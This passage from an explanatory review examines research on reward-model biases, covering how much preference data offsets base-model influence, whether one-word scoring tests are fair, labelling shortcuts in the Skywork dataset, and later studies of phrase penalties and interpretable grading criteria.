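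The weighting makes these scores good for finding differences in what models write but unsuitable as intensities, because a word that both models use often can get a large score from a small change in probability.

#### Whether more preference data removes it

To test the base model's influence, they trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models' rankings of agency and communion words narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. When they varied the amount of data from another dataset, more data narrowed the gap further, and closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

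This is good evidence that preference data can correct the base model, but two results suggest that the amount needed varies. A reward model they built on a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from the other two after about 100,000 comparisons. A large gap also remained between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that another team trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may have preserved its biases too.

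The controlled experiment is the most relevant to whether word scores can be read as intensities. Both reward models were trained on the same annotator choices, so any difference between their scores must come from something else. The annotators' comparisons presumably contained little about whether "freedom" is a better answer than "love", and what they left out came from the base model.

### Whether one-word answers are a fair test

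Developers don't train reward models to score single words. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes the training data for three of the ten models, a collection of 81,973 pairs of responses that average 527 tokens each. The developers of at least four of the other models have also used this collection. A model that scores such responses well could still give odd scores to "sonder" or a scrap of code.

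Christian and colleagues reply that their questions explicitly call for one word, and that the results held up across 54 versions. They also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens with an algorithm that keeps swapping tokens to raise the score, and found similar themes. But the answers it found were even less like ordinary writing. One of the best answers to the "greatest thing" question was "LIFE" with two asterisks before it and a full stop after it, which scored 9.4. The same model had scored the bare word below 3.9, so the punctuation added more than 5.5 points, which implies that over 99% of annotators would prefer the punctuated version. That figure is implausible, and it supports the objection that scores for such short answers are unreliable.

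The objection is a defense of the reward models, but it doesn't justify reading their word scores as intensities. If a model's scores are meaningless for single words, the difference between its scores for "freedom" and "love" is meaningless too.

Even scores within the normal range may not reflect human preferences. In the Skywork collection, humans labelled only about 17% of the pairs. Another reward model, ArmoRM, labelled 73%, and it is one of the ten models that Christian and colleagues tested. Some of the agreement between the models may therefore come from ArmoRM's labels. *RM-R1* (2025) reports that in about 30% of the collection, every rejected response contains a particular chat-formatting marker and no accepted response does. A reward model could get all of those pairs right by penalising the marker, and would then give it a very low score that readers' preferences could not explain.

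Models that judge full responses have related faults. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases when researchers isolated features such as flattery and vagueness. That is close to the 35% of pairs on which reward models and EloEverything users disagreed. However, the researchers chose features likely to cause disagreement, so the rate for ordinary responses should be lower.

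The ten models are also old for the field. Their successors in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) learned from 26 million pairs, more than 300 times as many. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested three of those successors and two other reward models. Scores for full responses still rose or fell with how typical the text was of particular language models. The correlations were weak, about 0.1 on average, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models.

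Fein and colleagues also tested a single phrase by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers to factual and mathematical questions and leaving the wrong answers unchanged. The reward models' accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by an average of 22.6%. The phrase evidently lowered scores enough to outweigh correctness in many cases.

They then reduced this penalty by removing one component from the models' internal activity. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% both before and after. Penalising the phrase heavily hardly affected the benchmark score, so a good score is no evidence that a model rewards or penalises a phrase by the right amount.

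In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) looked at full responses rather than single words. They searched for written grading criteria that would lead a language model to choose between responses as a reward model does. For one reward model, the best criteria matched about 76% of its choices and showed, for example, that it favoured concrete and confident answers even when these contained small errors. Such criteria are easier to check against what people want than a list of 128,000 scores, but they are too coarse to show how much the model would add or subtract for the word "ingested".

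An editor could measure that more directly by scoring the whole leaflet twice, once with "ingested" and once with "take". The difference between the scores would be the effect of the word choice in the kind of text the model learned from. The editor would still need readers' own choices to tell whether that effect matched their preferences.
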